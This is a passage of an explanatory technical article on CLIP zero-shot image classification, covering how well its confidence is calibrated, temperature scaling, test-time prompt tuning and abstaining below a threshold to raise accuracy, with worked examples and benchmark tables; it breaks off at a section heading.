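# Zero-shot classification with CLIP and selective prediction: whether calibrated confidence lets a model abstain to raise accuracy

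## How CLIP classifies images without task training, and how a classifier abstains

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Together they classify images without any training on the specific task. The user types a list of class names, and the classifier returns the one that best fits the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the user doesn't have to supply any labelled examples. The classifier also returns a confidence score, usually the highest probability it assigns to any class, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

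In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when that score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the image to a person or to a slower, more expensive system. If wrong answers tend to have low scores, the remaining answers will be right more often. Much of the research on CLIP's confidence concerns calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches its observed accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. A calibrated score is plausibly also the right score for abstaining, but that needs checking.

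CLIP is old for this field, but its encoders are still widely used. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, describe it as a foundation model for settings where labelled data are scarce. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, apply CLIP and related models to ordinary classification and to choosing between near-identical captions, such as "a girl walking a cat" and "a girl walking a dog". They also use these models to check captions written by larger models, rejecting a caption if its similarity to the image is too low. This check suits proprietary captioning models, which outside users cannot retrain.

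### From captions to class names

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million images paired with text. Its image encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. After both vectors are scaled to length one, their dot product is their cosine similarity, which can range from −1 to 1 and is higher when the image and sentence match better.

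Each training batch of N image-caption pairs gives N × N similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. For each image, the training loss treats the N captions as the options of a multiple-choice question and penalises a low probability on the true one. It does the same for each caption, with the N images as options, and averages the two penalties. The training is called "contrastive" because it moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

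Classification reuses the image-to-caption half of this exercise, with class names in place of captions:

1. Put each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Run each prompt through the text encoder. The resulting vectors serve for every image, so this happens once per list of classes.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt.
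5. Divide the similarities by the temperature, a number learned in pre-training, and apply the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one.
6. Return the class with the largest probability.

If $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and class $k$ of $K$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

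The largest $p_k$ is the maximum softmax probability, the usual confidence score.

During pre-training, the softmax ran over the captions in the same batch, but in use it runs over the names the user typed. The probabilities always sum to one, even if the photograph shows something that is not on the list, and adding a name lowers the probability of every other name. Nobody fitted the probabilities to the new list, so only measurement can show whether predictions with a probability of 0.95 are right 95 times in 100.

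The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy, so it can help to use several wordings. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes prompt ensembling as encoding several prompts per class and averaging their vectors. The averaging adds no computation per image. The original CLIP paper reports that using 80 prompts on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the single default prompt.

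### What the temperature does

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, give CLIP's learned temperature as 0.01. Training started it at 0.07, and the CLIP paper capped the scaling so that similarities could grow by a factor of 100 at most. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 with three class names. These look close together, and at a temperature of 1 the softmax would give each class about a third. At lower temperatures the picture is quite different:

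| Class | Similarity | Probability at 0.01 | Probability at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0.28 | 0.950 | 0.786 |
| Lynx | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.175 |
| Fox | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The class probabilities depend only on the gaps between the rescaled similarities. At a temperature of 0.01, the first two classes are 3 units apart, so the odds between them are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. At 0.02, they are 1.5 units apart and the odds fall to about 4.5 to 1. The answer is "tabby cat" at any positive temperature. Changing the temperature can therefore change a classifier's confidence a lot without affecting its accuracy, provided it always answers.

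*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a successor to CLIP from Google DeepMind. SigLIP is trained to judge separately whether each image-text pair in a batch belongs together, rather than to choose the correct match from the whole batch. The model multiplies the pair's similarity by a learned scale (the inverse of a temperature), adds a learned bias, and passes the result through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatches, training begins with a scale of 10 and a bias of −10, so that the first predictions are close to "no match". The aim was efficiency, since the sigmoid loss needs no normalisation across the whole batch. It clearly outperformed the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000, but the gap closed above that.

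*BiCLIP* (2026) notes that zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically still applies a softmax over the candidate classes. SigLIP's bias is the same for every class and cancels out, which leaves CLIP's formula with a different temperature. The softmax confidence therefore lacks a property of SigLIP's independent sigmoid scores, which need not sum to one and can all be low for an image that fits no class.

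### The benchmarks, and how often CLIP is wrong

Most of the measurements in this field come from the same few collections of images. Liang and colleagues use a suite of eleven, ranging from everyday objects to satellite pictures, and report the following accuracies for zero-shot CLIP with a mid-sized image encoder (ViT-B/16) and a single prompt:

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
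| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 93.96 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 88.20 |
| Food101 | dishes | 83.66 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 67.32 |
| ImageNet | objects and animals | 66.72 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 65.56 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 65.19 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 62.58 |
| DTD | textures | 44.33 |
| EuroSAT | land use from satellites | 42.05 |
| Aircraft | aircraft models | 23.85 |

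Four variants of ImageNet test classifiers on different images of the same kinds of objects. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected the same way as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions such as paintings and toys, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong.

The eleven accuracies average 64%. Stronger encoders do better. Zhai and colleagues reached 84.5% on ImageNet in 2023 by pairing a large, already trained image encoder with a new text encoder. But the spread between datasets matters more for abstention. The same model, with the same temperature, is right about pets nearly nine times in ten and about aircraft less than one time in four. A user can't tell from the accuracy on one task how far to trust the answers on another, so the obvious thing to check is the confidence score.

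### Answering or abstaining

A selective classifier has two parts: a predictor $f$, which names a class for every image $x$, and a selection rule $g$, which equals 1 when the classifier gives that answer and 0 when it abstains. In nearly all the work on CLIP the rule is a threshold: $g(x) = 1$ if the confidence score is at least $\theta$. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those. In symbols, with $\ell$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $E$ the average over inputs,

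$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. For example, a predictor that would classify 800 of 1,000 images correctly has 80% accuracy without abstention. Suppose that, with some threshold, it answers 700 and gets 630 of them right. Coverage is then 70%, selective risk is 10% and selective accuracy is 90%. Abstaining on the other 300 images avoids 130 errors but also withholds 170 correct answers.

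The idea of abstaining predates neural networks of this kind by half a century. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, wanted a machine to read characters damaged by poor printing or electrical noise, and included rejection among its possible decisions. He framed the problem as minimising either expected loss or the number of errors at a fixed rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between error and rejection rates.

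Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention $c$. If the top class has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$ and abstaining has a loss of $c$. Chow's rule is therefore to answer when $p$ exceeds $1-c$ and abstain otherwise. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for any number of classes and use $c = 0.2$ as an example, which puts the threshold at 0.8. With that threshold, the classifier answers for the tabby cat at a temperature of 0.01, where its confidence is 0.95. At 0.02, the same image and similarities give a confidence of 0.79, so it abstains.

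Chow's rule is therefore optimal only when the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. But the rule does not need every probability to be exact. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since the classifier answers either way.

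El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, revived the subject, named it selective classification and focused it on the trade-off between risk and coverage. They assumed an idealised setting in which some classifier in the permitted family makes no errors. The best way to guarantee zero risk in that setting is to abstain wherever the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. They noted that this differs from thresholding a confidence score, which they called "the commonly used heuristic". Thresholding still became the more popular method, probably because a large network already outputs a score, while nobody can enumerate all the networks that fit its training data.

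Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied selective classification to modern image classifiers. They argued that it is often impossible to specify costs, such as the cost of disengaging an autopilot relative to that of a wrong turn. In their version, the user sets a tolerable error rate, and an algorithm searches a labelled sample for the threshold that meets it with as much coverage as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as opposed to Chow's cost-based model. Using the maximum softmax probability as the score, Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the error on ImageNet to about 10% while answering 60% of the images. Their networks were trained on labelled ImageNet images, so extending the result to zero-shot classifiers requires further evidence.

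Setting the threshold from costs, as Chow did, means treating the score as the actual probability that the answer is right. A threshold set from labelled examples requires only that the score rank right answers above wrong ones, and Geifman and El-Yaniv noted that the score's absolute values did not matter for their purposes. A zero-shot user is assumed to have no labelled examples and so has to set the threshold from costs, which is why calibration looks most attractive for this user.

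Sarkar and colleagues, citing Chow, write that if a classifier's probability estimates are calibrated, the largest class probability is the optimal score for abstaining. Chow's proof assumes the true probability for each input, but the usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, compares confidence with accuracy only on average over groups of predictions. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) observe in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a predictor with no calibration error can still be useless, and give the example of one that predicts the average outcome for every input. Similarly, if a classifier is right 64% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.64, its confidence matches its accuracy, but any threshold makes it answer either every image or none.

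## Calibration, and how closely CLIP's confidence matches its accuracy

Perfect calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence. If $\hat p$ is the confidence attached to the predicted class $\hat y$, and $y$ is the true class, the condition is

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The condition concerns only the top class. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) contrast it with a stricter condition on the probabilities of all the classes together, and adopt the weaker one as more practical. The weaker condition is also the relevant one for abstaining on the maximum softmax probability, since the threshold applies only to the top class.

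Researchers can't check the condition directly, because almost no two images receive exactly the same confidence. Instead, they sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for these bins. If the classifier is calibrated, all the bars end on the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal show overconfidence, and bars above it show underconfidence. The diagram usually comes with a histogram of how many predictions each bin holds, since a large gap in a nearly empty bin matters little.

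The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions sorted into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the accuracy in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ its average confidence. Zero is perfect. All the ECEs below are in percentage points.

### How the bins change the answer

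Suppose a classifier labels 100 images and its confidence takes only four values:

| Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15 of 25 | 60% | −15 |
| 65% | 13 of 25 | 52% | +13 |
| 85% | 20 of 25 | 80% | +5 |
| 95% | 22 of 25 | 88% | +7 |

With ten bins of equal width, each row has its own bin, and the ECE is the average of 15, 13, 5 and 7, which is 10. Two bins of equal width, split at 50%, also give 10, because the three rows in the upper bin are all overconfident. With two bins that hold equal numbers of images, the ECE falls to 3.5, because the first two rows share a bin with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 56%, and their opposite errors nearly cancel. With a single bin, the ECE is 2.5, the difference between the average confidence (72.5%) and the accuracy (70%) over all images.

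Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it, because opposite errors cancel inside a bin and errors in the same direction add up. Narrow bins reduce this cancellation, but they hold few images and are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 25 answers at 80% confidence, the share of right answers will typically land about 6 points away from 80% by chance, and the formula counts a miss in either direction as error. With 2,500 answers, the typical miss is 0.6 points. The ECE measured on a small test set is therefore likely to be too high.

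Researchers have no standard way to compute ECE. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, while other studies discussed below used 10 or 15 bins, some with equal widths and some with equal numbers of images. Minderer and colleagues report that their conclusions held under other variants of ECE, but a difference of about a point between two papers probably means little. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin (15 points in the example, with ten bins).

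Overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others, however the bins are chosen. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to 100 photographs of pets and 100 photographs of aircraft, and gets 95 of the pets and 65 of the aircraft right. Its accuracy over the 200 images is 80%, so the ECE is zero, but for someone classifying only aircraft it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. ECE figures for separate datasets are therefore more informative than a pooled figure.

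### Why the early studies seemed to disagree

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that this trend had not continued. CLIP was the only model in their main comparison not trained on ImageNet, and they called it well calibrated given its accuracy.

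Two papers from 2023 then seemed to contradict each other on whether CLIP is well calibrated. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) measured 523 ImageNet classifiers and described CLIP as well calibrated. Its best version had an ECE of 1.3%, better than 96% of the other models. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine CLIP models on three other datasets with a range of prompts and concluded that zero-shot CLIP is miscalibrated.

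The 1.3% figure comes from a CLIP image encoder with a linear probe, a final layer trained on labelled ImageNet images, rather than from a zero-shot classifier. Galil and colleagues also tested nine zero-shot versions and found them better calibrated than most models of similar size, though the larger versions tended to be worse calibrated than the smaller ones. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 1.96 for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, using the same mid-sized encoder (ViT-B/16) as the accuracy table in the previous section, so CLIP can evidently be well calibrated on ImageNet without the trained layer.

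The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Galil and colleagues compared CLIP with other classifiers, many of which were worse calibrated. Levine and colleagues compared it with perfect calibration and with what a simple correction could achieve. So an ECE of 4 can be good by the first standard but poor by the second.

The two groups also tested different models. Galil and colleagues used the ones OpenAI released, while the nine that Levine and colleagues list come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that models trained on OpenAI's private dataset and models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs, tended to form separate clusters when plotted by accuracy and calibration. Models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were markedly worse calibrated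 than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The study attributes CLIP's reputation for good calibration mainly to OpenAI's models.

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 35 models, including SigLIP, in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*. As released, the vision-language models were not reliably better calibrated than classifiers trained on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP seems well calibrated on ImageNet, but the same architecture trained on other data, or the same model on another task, may not be as well calibrated.

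### Calibration by dataset

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and Jiang and colleagues both report the ECE of zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder on the eleven standard datasets. Sharifdeen and colleagues split each dataset's classes into two groups, "base" and "novel", because they later train prompts on the base group. Zero-shot CLIP trains on neither group, so for it the split just gives two smaller tasks per dataset.

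| Dataset | ECE, all classes (Jiang and colleagues) | ECE, base classes (Sharifdeen and colleagues) | ECE, novel classes (Sharifdeen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.96 | 1.51 | 2.09 |
| Food101 | 2.15 | 1.57 | 1.83 |
| SUN397 | 2.19 | 1.59 | 3.48 |
| Flowers102 | 2.82 | 3.11 | 4.91 |
| UCF101 | 3.06 | 3.24 | 5.52 |
| OxfordPets | 4.45 | 2.25 | 3.42 |
| StanfordCars | 4.45 | 3.74 | 3.31 |
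| Caltech101 | 5.07 | 6.49 | 1.55 |
| Aircraft | 5.42 | 3.03 | 6.55 |
| EuroSAT | 7.22 | 8.35 | 9.12 |
| DTD | 8.23 | 4.53 | 6.86 |
| Average | 4.27 | 3.58 | 4.43 |

These figures are low for a model that nobody tuned to the tasks. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the table gives bounds on CLIP's average confidence. On Aircraft, where Jiang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 23.88%, average confidence was at most about 29%. On OxfordPets, where accuracy was 88.20%, it was at least about 84% with the same temperature. CLIP's average confidence therefore gives a user some warning that a task is hard, even without labels.

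ImageNet, the dataset that made CLIP well known, has the lowest ECE in the first column. ECE is about four times higher on textures (DTD) and satellite images (EuroSAT). On the four ImageNet variants, Jiang and colleagues report ECEs of 3.14 for ImageNet-V2, 3.54 for ImageNet-R, 4.87 for ImageNet-Sketch and 8.33 for ImageNet-A.

On Caltech101, ECE is 6.49 on one group of classes and 1.55 on the other, a difference that an average would hide. The pictures come from one collection, and accuracy is above 94% on both groups. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the first group's accuracy of 97.2% helps to settle it. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 points of the 6.49, and the rest must be underconfidence. Jiang and colleagues likewise found CLIP underconfident in most bins on the whole dataset. If the threshold is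 set from costs, as in Chow's rule, an underconfident classifier will sometimes abstain when it should have answered.

### Temperature scaling and the model families

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective on most datasets despite having a single parameter. It works as follows:

1. Collect some labelled images, called the calibration set, and compute CLIP's logits for them. A logit is a similarity already divided by the temperature learned in pre-training.
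2. Divide every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax.
3. Choose the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log p_y$ over the calibration set, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class.
4. Use the same $T$ for all later images.

For CLIP, this means replacing the temperature of 0.01 with $0.01 \times T$. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same, but the order of the predictions by confidence can change, as the next section discusses. The quantity in step 3 penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it is not the ECE, and Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling sometimes made the ECE worse.

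Step 3 needs labels, which a zero-shot user is assumed not to have. Levine and colleagues proposed fitting $T$ once per model, on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of a …", and then using it for every other task. They compared this with fitting $T$ on labelled images from the target task itself. Each ECE below is an average over the scene dataset SUN397 and the small-picture datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

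| Image encoder | Training data | As released | $T$ from ImageNet | $T$ from the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 4.69 | 3.06 | 1.66 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 3.88 | 2.69 | 0.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 4.65 | 2.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 3.17 | 2.38 | 0.85 |
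| ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 3.67 | 2.47 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC, 15 million | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |
| ResNet-50 | CC, 12 million | 26.56 | 6.18 | 3.31 |

For the seven LAION models, the borrowed temperature roughly halves the average ECE, from 4.7 to 2.4, and a temperature fitted to the task lowers it to 1.0. For each ViT encoder that appears twice in the table, the version trained on more data was better calibrated as released. The two ResNet models are far worse calibrated, but they differ from the others in both architecture and amount of training data, so we can't tell from the table which is responsible.

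The best $T$ was about 1.55 for one of the models Levine and colleagues plotted and about 1.35 for another, and each model's value varied little between datasets and prompts. Both values are above 1, so these models were overconfident. In the previous section's example, a $T$ of 1.55 would lower the confidence in "tabby cat" from 0.95 to 0.86.

Tu and colleagues extended the result to their 35 models. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, still reduced the ECE on ImageNet-R, and one fitted with a single prompt worked for other prompts. Labelled images from the right domain helped, but 40 to 50 were nearly as good as the full set, even for ImageNet, where so few images leave most of the 1,000 classes without an example. This is plausible because temperature scaling estimates only one number. Vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each class, needed about 5,000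 images. After temperature scaling, the vision-language models had an average ECE of about 5, compared with 15 for ImageNet-trained classifiers, in tests that included drawings and artistic renditions.

There is less evidence on the newer model families. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Jacob (2025) compared one of OpenAI's CLIP models (which they label OpenCLIP) with SigLIP and MetaCLIP 2, a CLIP successor trained on more carefully selected data. They argue that the softmax loss makes captions compete during training, so one temperature is enough to bring confidence close to accuracy. SigLIP's loss treats each image-caption pair separately, which they say leaves flatter scores that a temperature corrects less well.

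Flat scores alone should not be a problem, because a lower temperature sharpens them. The test also used only 285 photographs of people sitting, standing or moving. With the simplest prompt, SigLIP got 36.5% of them right, barely better than guessing among three classes, while OpenAI's CLIP got 71.2% and MetaCLIP 2 got 68.8%. A score that low may reflect a fault in the set-up. Tu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well overall for a group of models that included SigLIP, which is some reason to doubt that SigLIP is a special case.

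### Fitting a temperature without labels

A temperature fitted on one task can be reused on another if the model is overconfident on both or underconfident on both. The LAION models seem to meet this condition, but OpenAI's CLIP probably doesn't. Its ECE on ImageNet is below 2, so a temperature fitted there should be close to 1 and would change little on other tasks, even EuroSAT and DTD, where the calibration error is largest. A temperature high enough to correct CLIP's overconfidence on one task would worsen its calibration on Caltech101, where it is already underconfident.

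Tu and colleagues generated the labelled images instead. They had the language model GPT-3 write descriptions of each class, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn these into pictures, and fitted the temperature on the pictures, each labelled with the class it was generated from. One picture per class was enough. Averaged over models and four sets of classes from ImageNet-Sketch, the ECE fell from 17 to 7, though on one of the four sets it was still 12. Synthetic pictures of broader categories, such as "bag" where the task required "backpack", helped less. The method requires a generator that can draw the classes, which is more likely for household objects than for satellite images or rare aircraft.

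### Why test-time prompt tuning spoils calibration

Another line of work uses unlabelled test images to raise accuracy. Its best-known method is TPT (test-time prompt tuning), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It adjusts the prompt separately for each image, with the aim of lowering the entropy of the prediction:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and greatest when all classes have equal probability. In the tabby cat example, it is 0.62 at a temperature of 0.02 and 0.21 at 0.01.

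TPT makes many random crops of the image and classifies each one. It keeps the crops whose predictions have the lowest entropy, averages their class probabilities, and adjusts the prompt's context (the vectors that stand in for words such as "a photo of a") to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image with the new prompt. Agreement between the kept crops can correct an answer that depended on the background, which presumably explains the gain in accuracy.

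Entropy minimization uses no labels, so it raises the probability of whichever class is ahead, whether or not that class is correct. On the four ImageNet variants, Jiang and colleagues found that TPT raised average accuracy from 57.19% to 59.80% and ECE from 4.97 to 12.09. TPS, which shifts the class vectors directly instead of changing the prompt, reached 63.23% accuracy with an ECE of 28.47. In the worst case, TPS on EuroSAT, accuracy was 44.56% and ECE was 48.99. Nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence, so the classifier's average confidence was around 90% even though it was wrong more often than right.

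Jiang and colleagues isolated the cause by looking only at images whose answer stayed the same. TPT kept the zero-shot answer for 83% of ImageNet-A. Accuracy on those images could not change, but average confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5. TPS kept 66% of the answers, and confidence on them rose by 29.7 points. Across all datasets and methods, larger drops in entropy went with larger increases in ECE.

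However, TPT lowered the ECE on some datasets, including Caltech101 (from 5.07 to 3.56), OxfordPets (from 4.45 to 2.73) and StanfordCars (from 4.45 to 1.87). On Caltech101, at least, zero-shot CLIP is underconfident, so the confidence TPT added improved calibration.

### Repairs

Some fixes for poor calibration change how the prompt is tuned. C-TPT (2024) spreads the class vectors apart during tuning, O-TPT (2025) pushes them towards right angles to each other, and A-TPT (2026) maximises the angles between them. SoC (2026) separates them while trying to preserve how the classes relate in meaning. Jiang and colleagues point out that all four are designed for prompt tuning, while many newer methods adapt something else.

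The alternative is to correct the probabilities afterwards. SaLS (2024) rescales each image's logits so that the distance between the largest and the smallest is the same as in the zero-shot prediction. This ignores all the classes in between, and after TPT it leaves much of the calibration error. Jiang and colleagues' ZAEC matches entropy instead. If adaptation lowered the entropy of an image's prediction, ZAEC raises the temperature $T$ from 1 until the entropy returns to its zero-shot value. Otherwise it leaves the prediction alone. It needs no labels and never changes the predicted class. If zero-shot CLIP gave the tabby cat a probability of 0.79 and adaptation raised this to 0.95 in the way a lower temperature would, ZAEC would bring it back to 0.79.

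The comparison below covers five adaptation methods. TDA stores features of earlier test images, DPE updates both image and text prototypes for each class, and DLAE adjusts the logits. The figures are averages over the four ImageNet variants, on which zero-shot CLIP has 57.19% accuracy and an ECE of 4.97.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE, no repair | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, SaLS | ECE, ZAEC |
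|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 59.80 | 12.09 | 6.74 | 9.97 | 5.64 |
| TPS | 63.23 | 28.47 | 14.14 | 25.10 | 8.19 |
| TDA | 58.51 | 10.93 | 7.05 | 9.33 | 5.59 |
| DPE | 63.87 | 22.37 | 10.80 | 18.09 | 6.68 |
| DLAE | 64.09 | 21.47 | 10.26 | 16.69 | 6.67 |

ZAEC gives all five methods their lowest average ECE, but none of them is then as well calibrated as plain zero-shot CLIP. Results on the other eleven datasets are a little better. There, DLAE with ZAEC is about seven points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP (70.91% against 64.03%), and its average ECE is slightly lower (3.84 against 4.27). Plain temperature scaling, with one $T$ taken from source data, gives DLAE a similar average ECE of 4.17, but it is erratic. For TDA on ImageNet-R, it raised the ECE from 1.50 to 10.95.

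Tuning prompts on a few labelled images similarly worsens calibration. CoOp, an early prompt-tuning method, had an average ECE of 12.45 on classes it was not trained on. Sharifdeen and colleagues cut this to 4.79 by adding two penalties to the training loss.

ZAEC's weakness is that it treats the zero-shot entropy as the correct level of uncertainty. On Caltech101, DPE had made an underconfident classifier more confident and lowered its ECE from 5.07 to 1.69, but ZAEC raised it again to 5.38. Jiang and colleagues present this as a boundary case and suggest an adaptive reference point as future work. Without labels, though, it is hard to see how a user could tell whether the extra confidence is justified.

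## Why calibration and the ability to rank errors are different properties

If a confidence score is calibrated, the answers above any threshold are provably at least as accurate as that threshold. The case for abstaining on calibrated confidence is that raising the threshold should therefore make the remaining answers more accurate, but this requires a further condition, which even a perfectly calibrated score may not meet.

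### From a calibrated score to selective accuracy

Let $S$ be the confidence score of a randomly chosen image, and let $C$ be 1 if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the score is exactly calibrated. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Among the images with score $s$, a share $s$ of the answers are right.
2. The images answered at threshold $t$ are a mixture of such groups, with scores from $t$ upwards. Their accuracy is therefore the average of their scores.
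3. Each of those scores is at least $t$, so their average is too.
4. Raising the threshold removes the lowest scores from the mixture, which can't lower the average of the rest.

In symbols,

$$\text{selective accuracy at } t = E[C \mid S \ge t] = E[S \mid S \ge t] \ge t.$$

With calibrated confidence, a zero-shot user who needs 90% accuracy could set the threshold at 0.9 without labelling any images. Accuracy would usually exceed 90%, because most of the answered images would score above the threshold. The average score of the answered images would also give their accuracy in advance.

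Step 1 requires exact calibration at every score above the threshold, which a low ECE does not guarantee. If confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 4 points over all images, the answered images could account for the entire difference. At 20% coverage, their accuracy could then be as much as 20 points below their average confidence (4 divided by 0.2). This maximum gap grows as the classifier answers fewer images.

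### Why the scores must vary

Nothing in the four steps says that accuracy will rise. The table compares three imaginary classifiers, all exactly calibrated and all 70% accurate when they answer everything:

| Scores | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every image | 70% | no threshold gives 50% coverage | 0.210 |
| 0.65 for half, 0.75 for half | 70% | 75% | 0.208 |
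| 0.45 for half, 0.95 for half | 70% | 95% | 0.148 |

The first classifier gains nothing, as with any constant score. The other two gain 5 and 25 points. In general, if a calibrated score has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier answers a share $c$ of the images, then

$$E[S \mid S \ge t] - E[S] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}}.$$

At 50% coverage the gain can't exceed the standard deviation, which is 0.05 for the second classifier and 0.25 for the third, so both reach the limit. At 80% coverage the limit is half the standard deviation.

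The Brier score in the last column is one way to detect the difference. It is the average squared difference between $S$ and $C$, and lower is better. Fisch and colleagues report it alongside calibration error because it splits into a squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term. All three classifiers have zero calibration error, so their Brier scores differ only because of sharpness. When calibration differs as well, a difference in Brier score could come from either term or both.

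A calibrated score can also vary too little to separate easy images from hard ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) starts from the true probability that the classifier is right about each image. Selective accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the answered images, whether or not the score is calibrated. At a given coverage, the best images to answer are therefore those with the highest true probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot, who wrote the paper, call the accuracy lost by answering a different set the ranking error.

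Calibration only requires a confidence score to equal the average probability that the model is correct on images with that score. In the earlier example, where pets and aircraft all have 80% confidence, answering only the pets would give 95% accuracy at 50% coverage. But no threshold can select the pets, because both groups have the same score. Answering a random half of the images would give 80% accuracy, so the ranking error at 50% coverage is 15 points even though the ECE is zero.

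A stricter condition, multicalibration, would rule this out. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups of the images as well as overall, and here it would fail for both pets and aircraft. Rabanser and Papernot cite a result by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that strong multicalibration is equivalent to a model being able to predict its own errors. This suggests testing a classifier by training a second model to predict its mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved. Strong multicalibration therefore implies good ranking, but ECE doesn't measure multicalibration because it pools all the images with similar confidence.

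### Good ranking without calibration

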